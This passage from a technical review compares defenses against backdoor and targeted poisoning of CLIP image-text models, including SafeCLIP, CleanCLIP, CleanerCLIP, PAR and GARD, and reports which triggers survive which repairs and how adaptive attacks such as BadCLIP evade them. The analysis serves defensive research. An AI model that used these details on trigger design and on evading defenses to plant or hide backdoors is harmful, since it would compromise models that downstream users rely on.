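At a poison rate of 0.1%, targeted poisoning of SafeCLIP succeeded for one of 16 images on the 1 million pairs, and the patch never succeeded. In the RoCLIP appendix, a filter based on one ordinary epoch was already useless at that rate. SafeCLIP's warm-up therefore seems to raise the poison rate at which similarity stops being informative, but a limit remains.

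The Blended trigger shows that limit more clearly than the patch trigger. Zhang and colleagues appear to have poisoned 5% of MSCOCO, about 4,000 pairs, for their backdoor tests. Against SafeCLIP, Blended succeeded 36.7% of the time, down from 92.5% without a defense, and the patch succeeded 0.33% of the time. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) retested SafeCLIP and reported a similar contrast between the two triggers. Targeted poisoning succeeded every time in that study.

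### Clean pairs that stay out

Zhang and colleagues also criticize SafeCLIP for treating too much clean data as harmful. They write that at a poison rate of 0.5%, more than 70% of the clean data ends up in the risky set, which harms the model's performance. They show no experiment for this figure, but it is plausible because SafeCLIP's own results imply an even higher share at 0.05%. At that rate, the risky set held 82% of CC3M and 89% of the 1 million pairs after the warm-up. Nearly all of these pairs are clean, since only a tiny part of the data is poisoned.

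SafeCLIP therefore withholds most of the data from the cross-modal loss at the start by design, not because poison rates are high, and the 70% figure describes one stage of training. Zhang and colleagues overstate this when they write that SafeCLIP discards the data, because the images and captions still contribute to the unimodal losses and many of the pairs later move into the safe set. The average accuracy on CC3M also shows little harm.

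Withholding the cross-modal loss probably makes it harder for the model to learn from unusual pairs. A photo of a rare animal, or an ordinary photo with an indirect caption like "our morning visitor", can have a low similarity because the model has seen few examples like it. Training on the pair with the cross-modal loss would help the model connect the image and caption, but SafeCLIP applies only unimodal losses until the similarity is high enough, and those cannot teach the model the animal's name. Yang and colleagues report accuracy by dataset and not by how common a subject is, so accuracy on rare subjects could have fallen without a visible drop in their averages.

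## Repairing a poisoned model by fine-tuning on clean pairs

SafeCLIP has to estimate which pairs are false while it trains on them. Someone with pairs known to be clean can instead repair the model after pretraining by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little longer on a much smaller dataset. A user who has downloaded a poisoned model has little other choice, since retraining from scratch would take the original data and a great deal of computing power. Bansal and colleagues designed CleanCLIP for this situation. On models trained on CC3M, it cut the success rates of the four standard backdoors from 84–100% to about 11% or less, and zero-shot accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

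### How the repair works

CleanCLIP fine-tunes the pretrained model on the combined objective described earlier, the contrastive loss plus the unimodal loss. Bansal's group used 100,000 clean pairs from CC3M, or 3.3% of the pretraining data. They trained for 10 epochs in batches of 64, with an initial learning rate of 0.00001, a fiftieth of the pretraining rate. The model processes 1 million pairs during the repair, compared with 192 million during pretraining. *Perturb and Recover* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2024) estimates that each CleanCLIP step takes 1.5 times as much computation as an ordinary one, because the altered copies must also pass through the encoders. Even so, the repair takes less than 1% of the computation used in pretraining.

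The same objective failed against three of the four backdoors during pretraining, probably because the contrastive loss kept pulling triggered images towards banana captions. The clean pairs contain neither triggers nor false captions, so fine-tuning on them does not reinforce the link between the two.

But when Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned on the same clean pairs with only the contrastive loss, the patch backdoor still succeeded 99.8% of the time. The model probably already fits ordinary pairs well, so this loss changes the encoders only slightly. And because no clean image shows the trigger, the loss doesn't penalize the model's response to it.

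The unimodal loss is new to the model and changes the encoders more. Because it trains the image and text encoders separately, their vectors drift out of alignment, which weakens true and false links alike. The contrastive loss then restores the links that the clean pairs support, and the link between trigger and banana is not one of them. This account largely follows the one that Bansal and colleagues give, and it fits their comparison of the losses. Each cell shows the attack success rate, with zero-shot accuracy in parentheses:

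| Backdoor | No repair | Contrastive loss only | Unimodal loss only | Both (CleanCLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 99.9% (19.1%) | 99.8% (18.5%) | 0.9% (13.1%) | 10.5% (18.1%) |
| Blended | 99.5% (18.3%) | 99.0% (17.8%) | 0.5% (11.1%) | 9.8% (18.1%) |
| Warp (WaNet) | 99.2% (18.8%) | 98.0% (17.9%) | 0.02% (12.8%) | 0.1% (18.7%) |
| Label-consistent | 83.6% (19.3%) | 70.1% (18.4%) | 0.9% (13.4%) | 11.1% (19.0%) |

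Fine-tuning with the unimodal loss alone removes the backdoors almost completely, but it also lowers the model's accuracy by about a third. CleanCLIP keeps the accuracy but leaves some of the backdoor in place. For three of the four triggers, about one in ten triggered images is still classified as a banana, which may be enough for an attacker who can submit many images.

The repair also changes the image encoder. When Bansal and colleagues ran a linear probe on ImageNet, the patch attack succeeded 89.8% of the time with the poisoned encoder and 3.7% with the repaired one. Accuracy stayed at about 40%.

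In the poisoned model, the squared distance between the vector of an image and that of its copy with the Blended trigger averaged 1.62 over 500 ImageNet images. It fell to 0.57 after CleanCLIP, compared with 0.40 in a model that had never seen poisoned data. CleanCLIP therefore brings the two vectors close together again, though not quite as close as in a clean model.

Their appendix also gives the average distance between triggered images and real photos of bananas, which is harder to interpret. It was 1.5 before the repair and 0.5 afterwards. In the poisoned model, the trigger evidently moved images towards the banana captions but not towards banana photos. After the repair, triggered images lie about as close to banana photos as to their own originals. The repair may have made all image vectors more alike, or the trigger may still move images towards bananas. The average distance between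 unrelated clean images in the repaired model would help decide between these explanations.

### Weight, amount and source of the clean data

Bansal and colleagues varied the weight of the unimodal loss from 0.5 to 8 while keeping the contrastive loss's weight at 1. The success rate of the Blended attack fell with every increase, and accuracy hardly changed. The success rate of the patch attack fell only slightly, from 10.5% at the default weight of 1 to 7.7% at a weight of 8.

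The amount of clean data matters much more for the patch:

| Backdoor | 10,000 clean pairs | 50,000 clean pairs | 100,000 clean pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 53.0% | 50.3% | 10.5% |
| Blended | 5.9% | 1.7% | 7.2% |
| Warp | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Label-consistent | 27.5% | 20.3% | 11.1% |

Accuracy stayed between 18% and 19% throughout, so a user who checked only accuracy would not notice that fine-tuning on 10,000 clean pairs had left half of the patch attacks working.

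Repairing a model takes more clean data after the two patch attacks than after the two that change the whole image. Singh and colleagues found the same pattern with their repair method, PAR, which pushes the encoders' vectors away from those of the poisoned model while the contrastive loss preserves accuracy. After PAR with 50,000 clean pairs, an attack using a striped patch still succeeded 76.8% of the time, compared with 42.4% after PAR with 250,000 pairs. An attack using faint stripes across the whole image succeeded 13.4% of the time with 50,000 pairs and 0.1% with 250,000.

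It is less clear whether the repair needs more varied data or just more training. If all the runs in the table lasted the default 10 epochs, the run with 10,000 pairs had a tenth as many training steps as the one with 100,000. Training on the 10,000 pairs for 100 epochs would separate the two explanations. The Blended results suggest that differences of a few points are mostly noise. Attack success rose from 1.7% to 7.2% when the clean data doubled, and it was 9.8% in the main comparison for what appears to be the same set-up.

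The clean pairs in these tests come from the same collection as the pretraining data. Bansal's group also tried 100,000 pairs from MSCOCO and from SBU Captions, another set of captioned photographs:

| Backdoor | Success after repair with MSCOCO | Success after repair with SBU Captions |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 29.3% | 2.5% |
| Blended | 0% | 19.7% |
| Warp | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| Label-consistent | 6.0% | 0.04% |

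Neither source is consistently better, and a user who doesn't know the trigger wouldn't know which to choose. In all eight runs, accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points, roughly a fifth, to about 15%. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to differences between the new pairs and CC3M. But they also raised the unimodal weight to 8 and the learning rate to 0.0005, fifty times the default, and such a high rate could reduce accuracy by itself. Repairing the model on CC3M pairs with these settings would show how much the source of the pairs matters.

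A simpler option for users who need only a classifier for a fixed set of classes is to fine-tune the image encoder on labeled images, without captions. When Bansal and colleagues did this with 50,000 ImageNet images, the attack success rate fell to 0% for three backdoors and 0.17% for the label-consistent one, and accuracy rose to about 41%. With 5,000 images, no attack succeeded, but accuracy was below 13%. This method does not repair the link between images and texts, so it doesn't help users who want zero-shot classification or image search.

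### The model pretrained on 400 million pairs

A model with 19% accuracy is of little practical use, so Bansal's group also repaired OpenAI's public CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder. To plant the backdoor, they fine-tuned the model for five epochs on 500,000 pairs from CC3M. Of these, 1,500 (0.3%) had the patch and a banana caption. They then applied CleanCLIP with 250,000 clean pairs:

| Model | Zero-shot accuracy | Patch success |
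|---|---|---|
| Original, from 400 million pairs | 59.6% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on poisoned pairs | 58.4% | 94.6% |
| After CleanCLIP | 57% | 17% |

This test does not show that CleanCLIP can remove a backdoor learned during web-scale pretraining. The model saw the poisoned pairs only in a short run after its original pretraining on 400 million pairs, and they made up one pair in 333 of that run. The same 1,500 pairs in the pretraining data would have made up about one in 270,000. A backdoor learned that way might be weaker because the poisoned pairs are so diluted, or harder to remove because the model learned it together with everything else.

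The experiment does reproduce another realistic attack, in which anyone can download a public model, fine-tune it on poisoned data and upload it again under a plausible name. For a user of such a model, cutting the attack's success rate from 94.6% to 17% is a large improvement, though about one attack in six would still work.

### CleanerCLIP and captions with changed meanings

CleanCLIP rewords captions but tries to keep their meaning. Xun, Liang and colleagues (2024) argue in *CleanerCLIP* that such small changes do not disturb a carefully designed backdoor. Their main example is BadCLIP, an attack that computes its trigger from the model. An ordinary trigger gathers images into a separate cluster, which the unimodal loss can break up. BadCLIP moves images with its trigger into the region the target class already occupies, so the loss has no separate cluster to break up.

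CleanerCLIP keeps the whole CleanCLIP objective and adds a loss on rewritten captions. In each epoch, the program chooses K pairs at random and does the following:

1. A parser finds the subject, the verb and the object of the caption, along with their adjectives.
2. The program builds a short true caption from these parts. "A brown deer stands in the snow" might become "brown deer stands in snow".
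3. It builds a false caption by replacing the adjectives, the verb or the nouns, such as "green deer stands in snow" or "brown lamp stands in soup".
4. The added loss pulls the image towards the true caption and pushes it away from the false one.

Xun's group calls the false captions counterfactual. The replacement words come from lists of 3,000 terms, compiled with the dictionary database WordNet and ChatGPT. They cover objects, properties and actions because the attacker could have used any word.

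With $I_i$ for the image vector, $P_i$ for the short true caption and $N_i$ for the false one, the image half of the loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_i,P_i\rangle/t_p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(\langle I_i,P_j\rangle/t_p)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(\langle I_i,N_k\rangle/t_n)}
$$

The text half swaps the roles of images and captions, and the added loss is the average of the image and text halves. The published formula has $N_i$ instead of $N_k$ in the last sum, which would count each image's own false caption K times. The formula here uses $N_k$, on the assumption that $N_i$ is a misprint. Both temperatures, $t_p$ and $t_n$, are 0.3 by default.

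The false captions make the task harder. Suppose the deer photo has a similarity of 0.5 to its true caption, 0.4 to "green deer stands in snow" and 0.2 to an ordinary caption about a truck. The true caption's share is 0.73 when the only alternative is the truck caption, but 0.58 when it is the green deer caption. The model therefore has to attend to individual words, and the text encoder changes more than it would with synonyms.

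Rewriting captions can remove a trigger that the clean images never show, possibly because the attack relies on a fixed match between the triggered images and the text vector for bananas. If training moves the text vectors, the triggered images no longer match the one for bananas. Xun and colleagues similarly describe the random replacements as breaking the link between trigger and target text, but the success rates below do not show which encoder is responsible.

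They tested CleanerCLIP on the public ResNet-50 model, again planting each backdoor by fine-tuning on 500,000 CC3M pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. Besides four known triggers, they used SIG, a faint wave pattern across the image, and SSBA, an invisible trigger that differs from image to image:

| Backdoor | No repair | Contrastive loss only | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 91.3% | 62.1% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
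| Blended | 68.7% | 40.5% | 13.3% | 12.8% |
| SIG | 80.1% | 7.7% | 10.1% | 1.4% |
| Warp | 91.8% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| SSBA | 50.1% | 3.8% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| BadCLIP | 99.3% | 96.2% | 69.9% | 17.9% |

The added loss helps a lot against BadCLIP and noticeably against SIG. Against the other four triggers, CleanCLIP already did about as well or left little of the backdoor to remove. Both methods reduced the poisoned models' accuracy by about 3.5 to 7.5 points. The reductions were similar, except that CleanerCLIP lost 1.3 points more in the BadCLIP test.

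The CleanCLIP results also differ from Bansal's own results on this model. Xun's group used twice as many clean pairs and a learning rate 4.5 times as high. The patch's success rate fell to 1.9%, compared with 17% in Bansal's test, but accuracy fell by 6.7 points, compared with 1.4. How well the repair works therefore depends heavily on how much accuracy the user is willing to give up.

In the contrastive-loss column, fine-tuning reduced the success rate of a backdoor that was itself planted by fine-tuning from 91.8% to 0.6%, without any unimodal loss. In Bansal's CC3M model, which learned the warp during pretraining, the same loss left the success rate at 98%. The two tests also differ in model quality and learning rate, but the gap is so large that how the backdoor entered the model probably matters. A repair that works on a backdoor from a short fine-tuning run could fail on one from pretraining.

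Two details of the experiment may favor the defenses. Xun and colleagues used the same 500,000 pairs for the attack and the repair, so the clean data included the original versions of the poisoned pairs. A real user would not have these, though 1,500 pairs in 500,000 may not matter much. They also rewrote 1,000 captions per epoch for most attacks and 3,000 for BadCLIP, which assumes the defender knows which attack to expect. A user could avoid this by always rewriting 3,000. In the BadCLIP tests, raising the number of rewritten captions from 50 to 3,000 reduced accuracy by only 0.2 points.

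The success rates count only the model's top prediction. Xun's group also measured how often bananas were among the ten most likely classes. After CleanerCLIP, they were for 46.7% of images with the Blended trigger and 28.1% of those with the BadCLIP trigger, compared with the 1% expected from picking ten of the 1,000 classes at random. The repair evidently weakened these triggers but did not eliminate their effect. Xun and colleagues say they do not know how well the method works against triggers in text.

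### Where a user could get clean pairs

Clean pairs are easy to find in these experiments because the researchers planted the poison and know which pairs contain it. Even so, Bansal and colleagues had to assume that the copy of CC3M they downloaded in January 2022 contained no other poison. A user who suspects that the pretraining data was poisoned doesn't know which pairs are affected.

Drawing the fine-tuning pairs at random from the pretraining data is risky. If 1,500 of 3 million pairs are poisoned, a sample of 100,000 contains about 50 of them. Filtering the data first only partly helps. Bansal's group adapted Anti-Backdoor Learning, a supervised-training method that tries to detect poisoned examples and make the model unlearn them. It found 65% of the pairs with the patch, 54% of those with the Blended trigger and 3 of the 1,500 label-consistent ones. If those pairs were removed, a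 sample of 100,000 would still contain about 18, 23 and 50 poisoned pairs, respectively.

The repair can still work if a few poisoned pairs remain in the fine-tuning data. Singh and colleagues put 50 images with faint stripes and false captions into their 250,000 clean pairs and repaired the model with PAR. The backdoor's success rate fell from 95.6% to 10.7%, compared with 0.1% when the data was entirely clean. *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective* (Verma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023) reports that CleanCLIP also works with a few poisoned pairs if the model was pretrained with the contrastive loss alone, but fails even with clean data if unimodal losses were added during pretraining.

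Singh and colleagues point out that checking 250,000 pairs by hand would be expensive. It would also miss label-consistent poisoned pairs, whose captions are true. Bansal and colleagues assume instead that users have data from their own application. A hospital or a shop may well have trustworthy images with descriptions, but fine-tuning on such a narrow collection could reduce accuracy on everything else, as even the switch to MSCOCO may have done.

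Synthetic data avoids the search for clean web pairs. Singh and colleagues used SynthCLIP, a collection of captions with images from a text-to-image model, to repair a CLIP model with a vision transformer. These are again results for PAR, not CleanCLIP:

| Data for the repair | Striped patch: success | Striped patch: accuracy | Text overlay: success | Text overlay: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
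| 250,000 pairs from CC3M | 50.1% | 54.4% | 37.3% | 56.1% |
| 250,000 synthetic pairs | 15.9% | 50.0% | 5.9% | 49.5% |
| 500,000 synthetic pairs | 3.7% | 48.0% | 5.2% | 49.3% |

The synthetic pairs removed more of both backdoors than the real pairs did, but reduced accuracy by a further 4 to 7 points. They may work better only because they differ more from the pretraining data and so change the model more. If so, stronger fine-tuning on real pairs might remove as much of the backdoors with a similar loss of accuracy. An attacker's trigger is unlikely to appear in generated images by accident, although the image generator's own training data could also have been poisoned.

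Even with clean pairs, a user who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure the attack success rate. The user therefore has no direct way to choose the weight of the unimodal loss or decide when to stop fine-tuning, a problem that Verma and colleagues also study. The safest course is to train until accuracy has fallen as far as the user can accept, but accuracy doesn't show whether the backdoor is gone.

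### Targeted poisons

All these repair results concern backdoors, so they don't show whether fine-tuning can correct a model poisoned to misclassify a single photo the attacker chose. There are reasons to expect either outcome.

As in pretraining, clean pairs that show deer should pull a poisoned deer photo back towards deer captions, and the unimodal loss should help by making the image encoder rely on general features. A targeted poison might be easier to remove than a backdoor, because no clean image shows the backdoor's trigger and so the clean pairs cannot correct it directly.

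However, the model may have memorized details that only this photo has. Fine-tuning on pictures of other deer could leave the response to those details unchanged, much as the contrastive loss alone left the patch backdoor in place. If the target shows an unusual object or a particular person, the clean data may contain nothing similar enough to correct the model's response.

Researchers could test this by fine-tuning the models that Yang and colleagues poisoned with 16 target images and counting how many targets return to their true class. A user who doesn't know the target could not run this test. A backdoor affects every image with the trigger, so an investigator has many chances to notice it, but a targeted poison may affect only one photo.

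## Retests by other groups with new triggers, objectives and attacks

Most of the favorable results so far come from people who designed a defense and chose the attacks to test it. Other groups have retested the defenses with a different pretraining loss, different-looking triggers, and more capable attackers. They mostly tested CleanCLIP, since anyone can apply it to a downloaded model, and found many backdoors that survive it. How many survive depends heavily on CleanCLIP's settings. Because pretraining is expensive, most of these groups planted their backdoors by briefly fine-tuning the public CLIP model. Their results therefore apply more directly to a tampered download than to poisoned web data.

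### Models pretrained with unimodal losses

Some developers already use unimodal losses in pretraining because they can raise accuracy. SLIP, a variant of CLIP, adds one for images. Verma and colleagues tested whether CleanCLIP still works on models pretrained this way. They pretrained models on poisoned sets of 3 million and 6 million pairs, using either the contrastive loss alone or the sum of the contrastive and unimodal losses. They counted a repair as successful if it cut the backdoor's success rate to about 5% or less without a significant loss of zero-shot accuracy.

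CleanCLIP could meet this standard when pretraining used only the contrastive loss. It failed when pretraining used the combined objective, even after an extensive search over CleanCLIP's settings, so poor tuning is an unlikely explanation. The attacker was the usual one, who adds poisoned pairs but doesn't control training. This is also one of the few retests in which the model learned the backdoor during pretraining.

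This is probably because the unimodal loss has little left to change in these models. Suppose a deer photo has a similarity of 0.5 to its own altered copy, and 0.3 and 0.2 to the copies of two other photos. With τ = 0.1, its own copy has a share of 0.84, and the loss pulls the photo and its copy together with a strength of 1.6. In the earlier example, where the photo was already close to its copy, the pull was only about 0.01. If pretraining with the unimodal loss has brought photos that close to their copies, CleanCLIP hardly changes the image encoder.

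Another possible reason is that the backdoor was harder to remove. Verma and colleagues found that the combined objective gave higher zero-shot accuracy, and a better model may also learn the trigger more strongly, although Bansal's group had seen accuracy fall in three of its four runs with the same kind of objective. Testing a repair that relies on a different loss could separate the two explanations. The repair should still work if the unimodal loss simply had little left to reduce, but work poorly if the backdoor is harder to remove. None of the repair methods described below has been tested this way.

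Under either explanation, using the unimodal loss in both pretraining and later repair does not give a developer two independent layers of protection. In pretraining, the combined objective left three of the four standard backdoors largely intact, and it also spoils the later repair. SafeCLIP also trains its suspect images and captions with unimodal losses, so a backdoor that survives SafeCLIP might also resist CleanCLIP, though nobody has tested that combination. A user who downloads a model needs to know which losses it was trained with before relying on CleanCLIP.

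### Triggers that the augmentations do not resemble

The standard patch and Blended triggers consist of random noise. Singh and colleagues suspected that CleanCLIP removes these triggers because its augmentations distort images in similar ways, so they replaced the noise with simple patterns: colored stripes (in a small patch or faintly across the whole image), low-contrast triangles, and the word "Watermarked" printed over the picture.

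Their attacker contaminates the data and knows nothing about the model. They planted each backdoor by fine-tuning the public ResNet-50 CLIP model for five epochs on 400,000 pairs, 2,000 of them poisoned (0.5%). CleanCLIP and PAR, their own method, then had 250,000 clean pairs for the repair. The table shows attack success rates on ImageNet:

| Trigger | Poisoned model | RoCLIP | CleanCLIP | PAR |
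|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of noise | 99.2% | 75.1% | 14.5% | 6.3% |
| Patch of stripes | 99.8% | 82.0% | 62.3% | 42.4% |
| Blended noise | 99.4% | 1.5% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Faint stripes | 95.6% | 7.0% | 61.8% | 0.1% |
| Triangles | 85.7% | 37.1% | 48.7% | 10.3% |
| Text overlay | 95.6% | 59.1% | 42.4% | 18.1% |
| Warp | 99.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CleanCLIP was much less effective against all four new patterns than against noise. The gap was mostly larger with a vision transformer as the image encoder. After CleanCLIP, the noise patch still worked 6.4% of the time, compared with 86.8% for the striped patch and 91.4% for the triangles.

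The formula for the unimodal loss suggests why. The clean pairs contain no triggers, so the loss can teach the encoder to ignore a trigger only if the altered copies contain something like it. Rotating and recoloring a photo teaches the encoder to ignore rotation and color, but none of the copies adds a printed word, so the encoder gets no direct training signal to ignore one.

Singh's group added stripes to CleanCLIP's augmentations. The attack's success rate then fell from 61.8% to 0.1% with faint stripes as the trigger, but only from 42.4% to 34.6% with a text overlay. This is good evidence that the choice of augmentations determines which triggers CleanCLIP removes, so a user would have to guess the trigger's pattern in advance.

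RoCLIP's results do not fit the same explanation. It stopped the faint stripes but failed against both patches, including the one made of noise, so whether the trigger was a patch seems to have mattered more than its structure. The test was also unfavorable to RoCLIP, which Yang and colleagues designed for pretraining from scratch. Singh and colleagues used it to fine-tune the finished public model on the poisoned pairs, with matching in every third epoch. Matching in every second epoch did no better, and the striped patch succeeded 83.2% of the time. In Yang and colleagues' own pretraining runs at that frequency, a patch never succeeded. A pretrained model may learn a backdoor differently under RoCLIP than a new one does.

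For CleanCLIP, the comparison was more careful. Singh and colleagues searched for good settings on the striped patch and kept them for all other triggers. The results with a batch size of 256 show how much depends on this choice:

| Learning rate | Epochs | Zero-shot accuracy | Success of striped patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 5 | 55.5% | 89.1% |
| 0.00002 (chosen) | 5 | 53.0% | 62.3% |
| 0.00003 | 5 | 49.8% | 16.8% |
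| 0.00002 | 10 | 49.7% | 33.0% |

Raising the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.00003 cut the success rate by 72 points and accuracy by less than 6. Giving the unimodal loss more weight left the striped patch's success rate roughly level, even at a weight of 1,000, which also damaged accuracy. Singh's group infers that CleanCLIP removes backdoors by damaging the original model and that its added loss contributes nothing. This holds for triggers that the augmentations do not resemble, but it goes too far as a general claim, because the loss did contribute in the group's own experiment with stripes among the augmentations.

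### PAR and the distance from the poisoned model

PAR, short for Perturb and Recover, doesn't try to imitate the trigger. It keeps a frozen copy of the poisoned model and pushes the vectors of the model under repair away from those of the copy. With $\phi$ for the image encoder and $\phi_P$ for its frozen copy, the average squared distance over a batch of N clean images is

$$
S_{\phi}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lVert\phi(x_n)-\phi_P(x_n)\rVert^2
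$$

and $S_{\psi}$ is the same quantity for the captions. The complete loss subtracts these distances from the contrastive loss until they pass a threshold, here written θ:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{PAR}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}-\tfrac12\left(\mathbb{1}[S_{\phi}\le\theta]\,S_{\phi}+\mathbb{1}[S_{\psi}\le\theta]\,S_{\psi}\right)
$$

The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 while the condition in brackets holds and 0 afterwards. Once both distances exceed θ, only the contrastive loss remains, and the model recovers its accuracy on clean pairs.

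Singh and colleagues set θ to 2.15, which corresponds to an average cosine similarity of about −0.08. This is a drastic change, because it puts the repaired model's vectors at slightly more than a right angle to the old ones.

Moving the vectors far doesn't guarantee that the backdoor disappears. If both encoders reversed the sign of every vector, all vectors would move as far as possible, yet every similarity between an image and a caption would stay the same, including that between triggered images and banana captions. The loss formula allows this solution. In experiments, training usually finds a better one, but not always, as the striped patch remains at 42.4%.

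To compare PAR with CleanCLIP at equal accuracy, Singh's group chose θ so that both methods reached about 53% accuracy on the striped patch. PAR also had its own learning-rate schedule. When both methods used CleanCLIP's schedule, PAR left attack success at 51.5% for the striped patch and 25.4% for the faint stripes, against about 62% for CleanCLIP on each. Three PAR runs on the striped patch had a standard deviation of 6.1 points, so PAR's lead on that trigger is modest, but its lead on the faint stripes is clear.

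PAR also uses some augmentation, adding random noise to some images and cutting a tiny square out of others. The faint stripes still succeeded 18.7% of the time with the cutout alone, and 0.2% of the time with the noise alone. Part of PAR's advantage over CleanCLIP on faint patterns may therefore come from a better choice of augmentation.

PAR also did better than CleanCLIP on a larger vision transformer, which Singh and colleagues poisoned at a rate of 1%. With the striped patch, the attack success rate was 84.5% after CleanCLIP and 0% after PAR, though PAR's accuracy was 3 points lower. The defenses sometimes did far worse in retrieval, where the model searches for the captions that best fit an image, than in classification. With the triangle trigger and the smaller vision transformer, PAR cut the success rate in classification to 15.9%, but in retrieval an attacker's caption still appeared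 among the top five for 91.5% of triggered images.

Repairing a model as a precaution also lowers its accuracy if the model was clean. PAR reduced the accuracy of the unpoisoned public model from 59.6% to 54.3%.

All these backdoors came from fine-tuning. Singh and colleagues also trained one model from scratch on 1 million CC3M pairs, 0.05% of them poisoned with the Blended trigger from SafeCLIP's developers. PAR reduced the attack success rate from 91.3% to 0%. But that model had only 5.9% accuracy on ImageNet, and the trigger was noise, which PAR also removes easily when the backdoor comes from fine-tuning. It remains unclear whether PAR can remove a structured trigger learned in pretraining.

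### GARD and augmentation by search

If random changes miss a trigger, the defender can search for changes to which the poisoned model is unusually sensitive. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GARD*, did this for each clean training image. Their program looks for a small change δ to the pixels that moves the image's vector as far as possible from its original position:

$$
\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\bigl[1-\cos\bigl(f(x+\delta),f(x)\bigr)\bigr]
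$$

The limit ε is 8/255, so no color value changes by more than about 3% of its range. A second search finds the most disruptive 32 × 32 patch for the center of the image. Each search takes six steps. The program then holds the unaltered image's vector fixed and trains the encoder to produce that vector for both altered images. It also keeps the contrastive loss to preserve accuracy.

The method searches for a whole-image change and a patch without needing the trigger or the target class. Wang and colleagues found that in two poisoned vision transformers, the search pointed to the attacker's class. When the trigger was spread over the whole image, the whole-image change raised the probability of that class by 31 percentage points, while the patch had almost no effect. When the trigger was a small patch, the patch found by the search had the larger effect, although it was four times the trigger's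 area and in a different place. It raised the probability by only 3.4 points, but none of the other 999 classes gained more.

Wang's group compared several repairs on the same poisoned models. The attacks differ in what the attacker can do. For the patch, Blended and SIG, the wave pattern described earlier, the attacker only contaminates data. BadCLIP computes its trigger from a model. In BadEncoder and BadVision, the attacker alters the image encoder directly. Without a repair, success rates were between 84.7% and 99.9%. The table gives them after each repair, first for the vision transformer and then for the ResNet-50:

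| Attack | CleanCLIP | PAR | GARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 31.5% / 22.0% | 41.2% / 1.0% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Blended | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0.1% / 0.2% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| SIG | 8.0% / 1.2% | 43.2% / 0.2% | 0.9% / 0.5% |
| BadEncoder | 0.0% / 0.1% | 0.1% / 0.0% | 0.1% / 0.0% |
| BadCLIP | 77.5% / 20.0% | 19.6% / 2.5% | 0.8% / 0.0% |
| BadVision | 18.4% / 28.7% | 11.8% / 2.1% | 0.6% / 0.1% |

GARD is the only method in the comparison with less than 1% in all twelve cases. It also had higher accuracy than CleanCLIP and PAR in every case, but the accuracy comparison is uneven because GARD trained on 20,000 labeled ImageNet images, with captions such as "a photo of a deer", and was also tested on ImageNet. CleanCLIP and PAR trained on 500,000 CC3M pairs. Fine-tuning the BadCLIP model on the ImageNet images with the contrastive loss alone raised its accuracy from 60.6% to 62.7%, so the data helped even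 without GARD.

Wang and colleagues therefore gave all methods the same 20,000 images. Attack success rates for the patch, BadCLIP and BadVision then stayed above 80% after CleanCLIP and above 77% after PAR. Using the same images removes the difference in data, but ten epochs on 20,000 images contain only a twenty-fifth as many training steps as ten epochs on 500,000 pairs, and Wang and colleagues do not mention retuning for this test. The weaker results are unsurprising, because CleanCLIP's results depend so much on how far the repair moves the model.

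A retrieval test is more convincing because GARD trained for it on 20,000 CC3M pairs and had no ImageNet advantage. Attack success stayed below 3% for all six backdoors, but clean retrieval accuracy fell in some cases, including from 81.1% to 73.5% for the SIG model.

Both searches are necessary. Without the patch search, BadCLIP succeeded 99.8% of the time, and without the whole-image search, BadVision succeeded 36.6% of the time. These results don't show what happens with a trigger that fits neither search. The six attacks did not include the triangles or the text overlay that CleanCLIP and PAR were less effective against. A text overlay changes some pixels by far more than 3% and spreads over more of the picture than a central square.

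Wang's group also built two attacks against GARD that assume the attacker controls the poisoning run and knows every setting of the defense. One simulates the repair during training and rewards backdoors that survive it. The other trains the model to hide the sensitivity that GARD's searches look for. GARD reduced the success rate of both to below 1% on each of two base attacks. These tests are harder than those most defenses in this field have undergone, although GARD's own developers designed them.

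GARD is very sensitive to poison in the supposedly clean data. When Wang and colleagues added a single image with the BadCLIP trigger and the attacker's label to the 20,000 clean images, the attack's success rate after the repair rose from 0.8% to 19.0%. It reached 68.7% with two such images and 98.8% with 20. PAR was much less affected by 50 poisoned pairs among 250,000, though that test used a different trigger. GARD's smaller set is at least feasible to inspect, because a person can check 20,000 images against simple class labels, and the poisoned images in this experiment were visibly mislabeled.

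### BadCLIP and the effect of tuning

Liang and colleagues introduced BadCLIP in 2024. Its trigger moves images into the region that the target class already occupies. The attacker needs access to the model, or a very similar one, to compute the trigger. In all the tests below, the poisoning took place during fine-tuning.

Four groups have measured how often BadCLIP still succeeds after CleanCLIP is applied to a ResNet-50 model, with results ranging from 20% to 90%. According to Singh and colleagues, the attack's developers measured 89.6%. Xun's group measured 69.9%, Singh's group 40.1% and Wang's group 20.0%.

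The gap between 89.6% and 40.1% is the most informative. Singh and colleagues used the poisoned model published by the attack's developers, and accuracy after the repair was almost the same, at 53.8% and 54.0%. CleanCLIP's settings therefore account for most of the difference, and a group presenting a new attack has little reason to look for settings that stop the attack.

The choice of encoder does not explain the spread in attack success rates. Singh's group found that BadCLIP succeeded 19.6% of the time on a vision transformer after CleanCLIP, about half its rate on the ResNet-50. Wang's group found a higher rate on the transformer than on the ResNet-50, at 77.5%. Each group computed its own trigger, and they used different amounts of clean data.

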